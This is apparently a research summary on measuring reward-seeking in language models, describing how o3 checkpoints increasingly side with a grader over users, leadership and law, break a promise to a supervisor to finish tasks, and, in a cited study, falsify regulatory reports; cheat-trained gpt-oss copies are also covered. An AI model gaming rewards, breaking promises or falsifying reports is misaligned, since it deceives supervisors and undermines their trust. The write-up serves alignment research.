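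A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, so the model being tested has no example to imitate. Højmark and colleagues first tried documents about a single party, but models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because a model may recognise that as a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and a fictional EU law. How much the models favored one of these other parties over another changed little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

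A further test made the choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete the task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty |
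|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. In the regularised best response, a change of d in the reward multiplies the odds by exp(d/β), which gives a d/β of about 0.75 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version may have put more weight on reward or believed the documents about the grader more firmly.

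Late in training, the model broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did with a grader that rewards finishing. The main change is therefore the drop to 9%, which suggests that the model's honesty depended on whether it thought honesty would score well. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a test where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

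Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models with known tendencies. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the party it had been trained to please. In a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A Kimi K2.5 model with similar training changed much less. Højmark and colleagues say this fits Redwood's view that the model had learned to cheat only weakly.

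The o3 results come from one training run and from unreleased versions, so they do not show how the released model behaves. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and in some settings the models seldom recalled the beliefs the documents were meant to instil. Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that some feature of the documents favoured the grader. The measure also does not show why a model sides with the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other goal, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible.

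Reward-design theory assumes a learner that does whatever the grader rewards, so the late version fits the theory better than the early one. But such a learner has an incentive to exploit errors in the reward, and the theory does not predict what it will do when nobody is grading. Under a threshold reward, it would also have no reason to prefer an excellent response to one that barely passes.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to suggest one way reward-seeking could spread. A habit that works in only one training environment is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in every environment. If 10,000 training steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit has 100 chances to be reinforced and the general strategy has 10,000. In this model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail over local habits,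 and with enough variety it can do so even if it is very unlikely at first. The o3 results do not test this prediction directly, because they compare earlier and later stages of a single run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.
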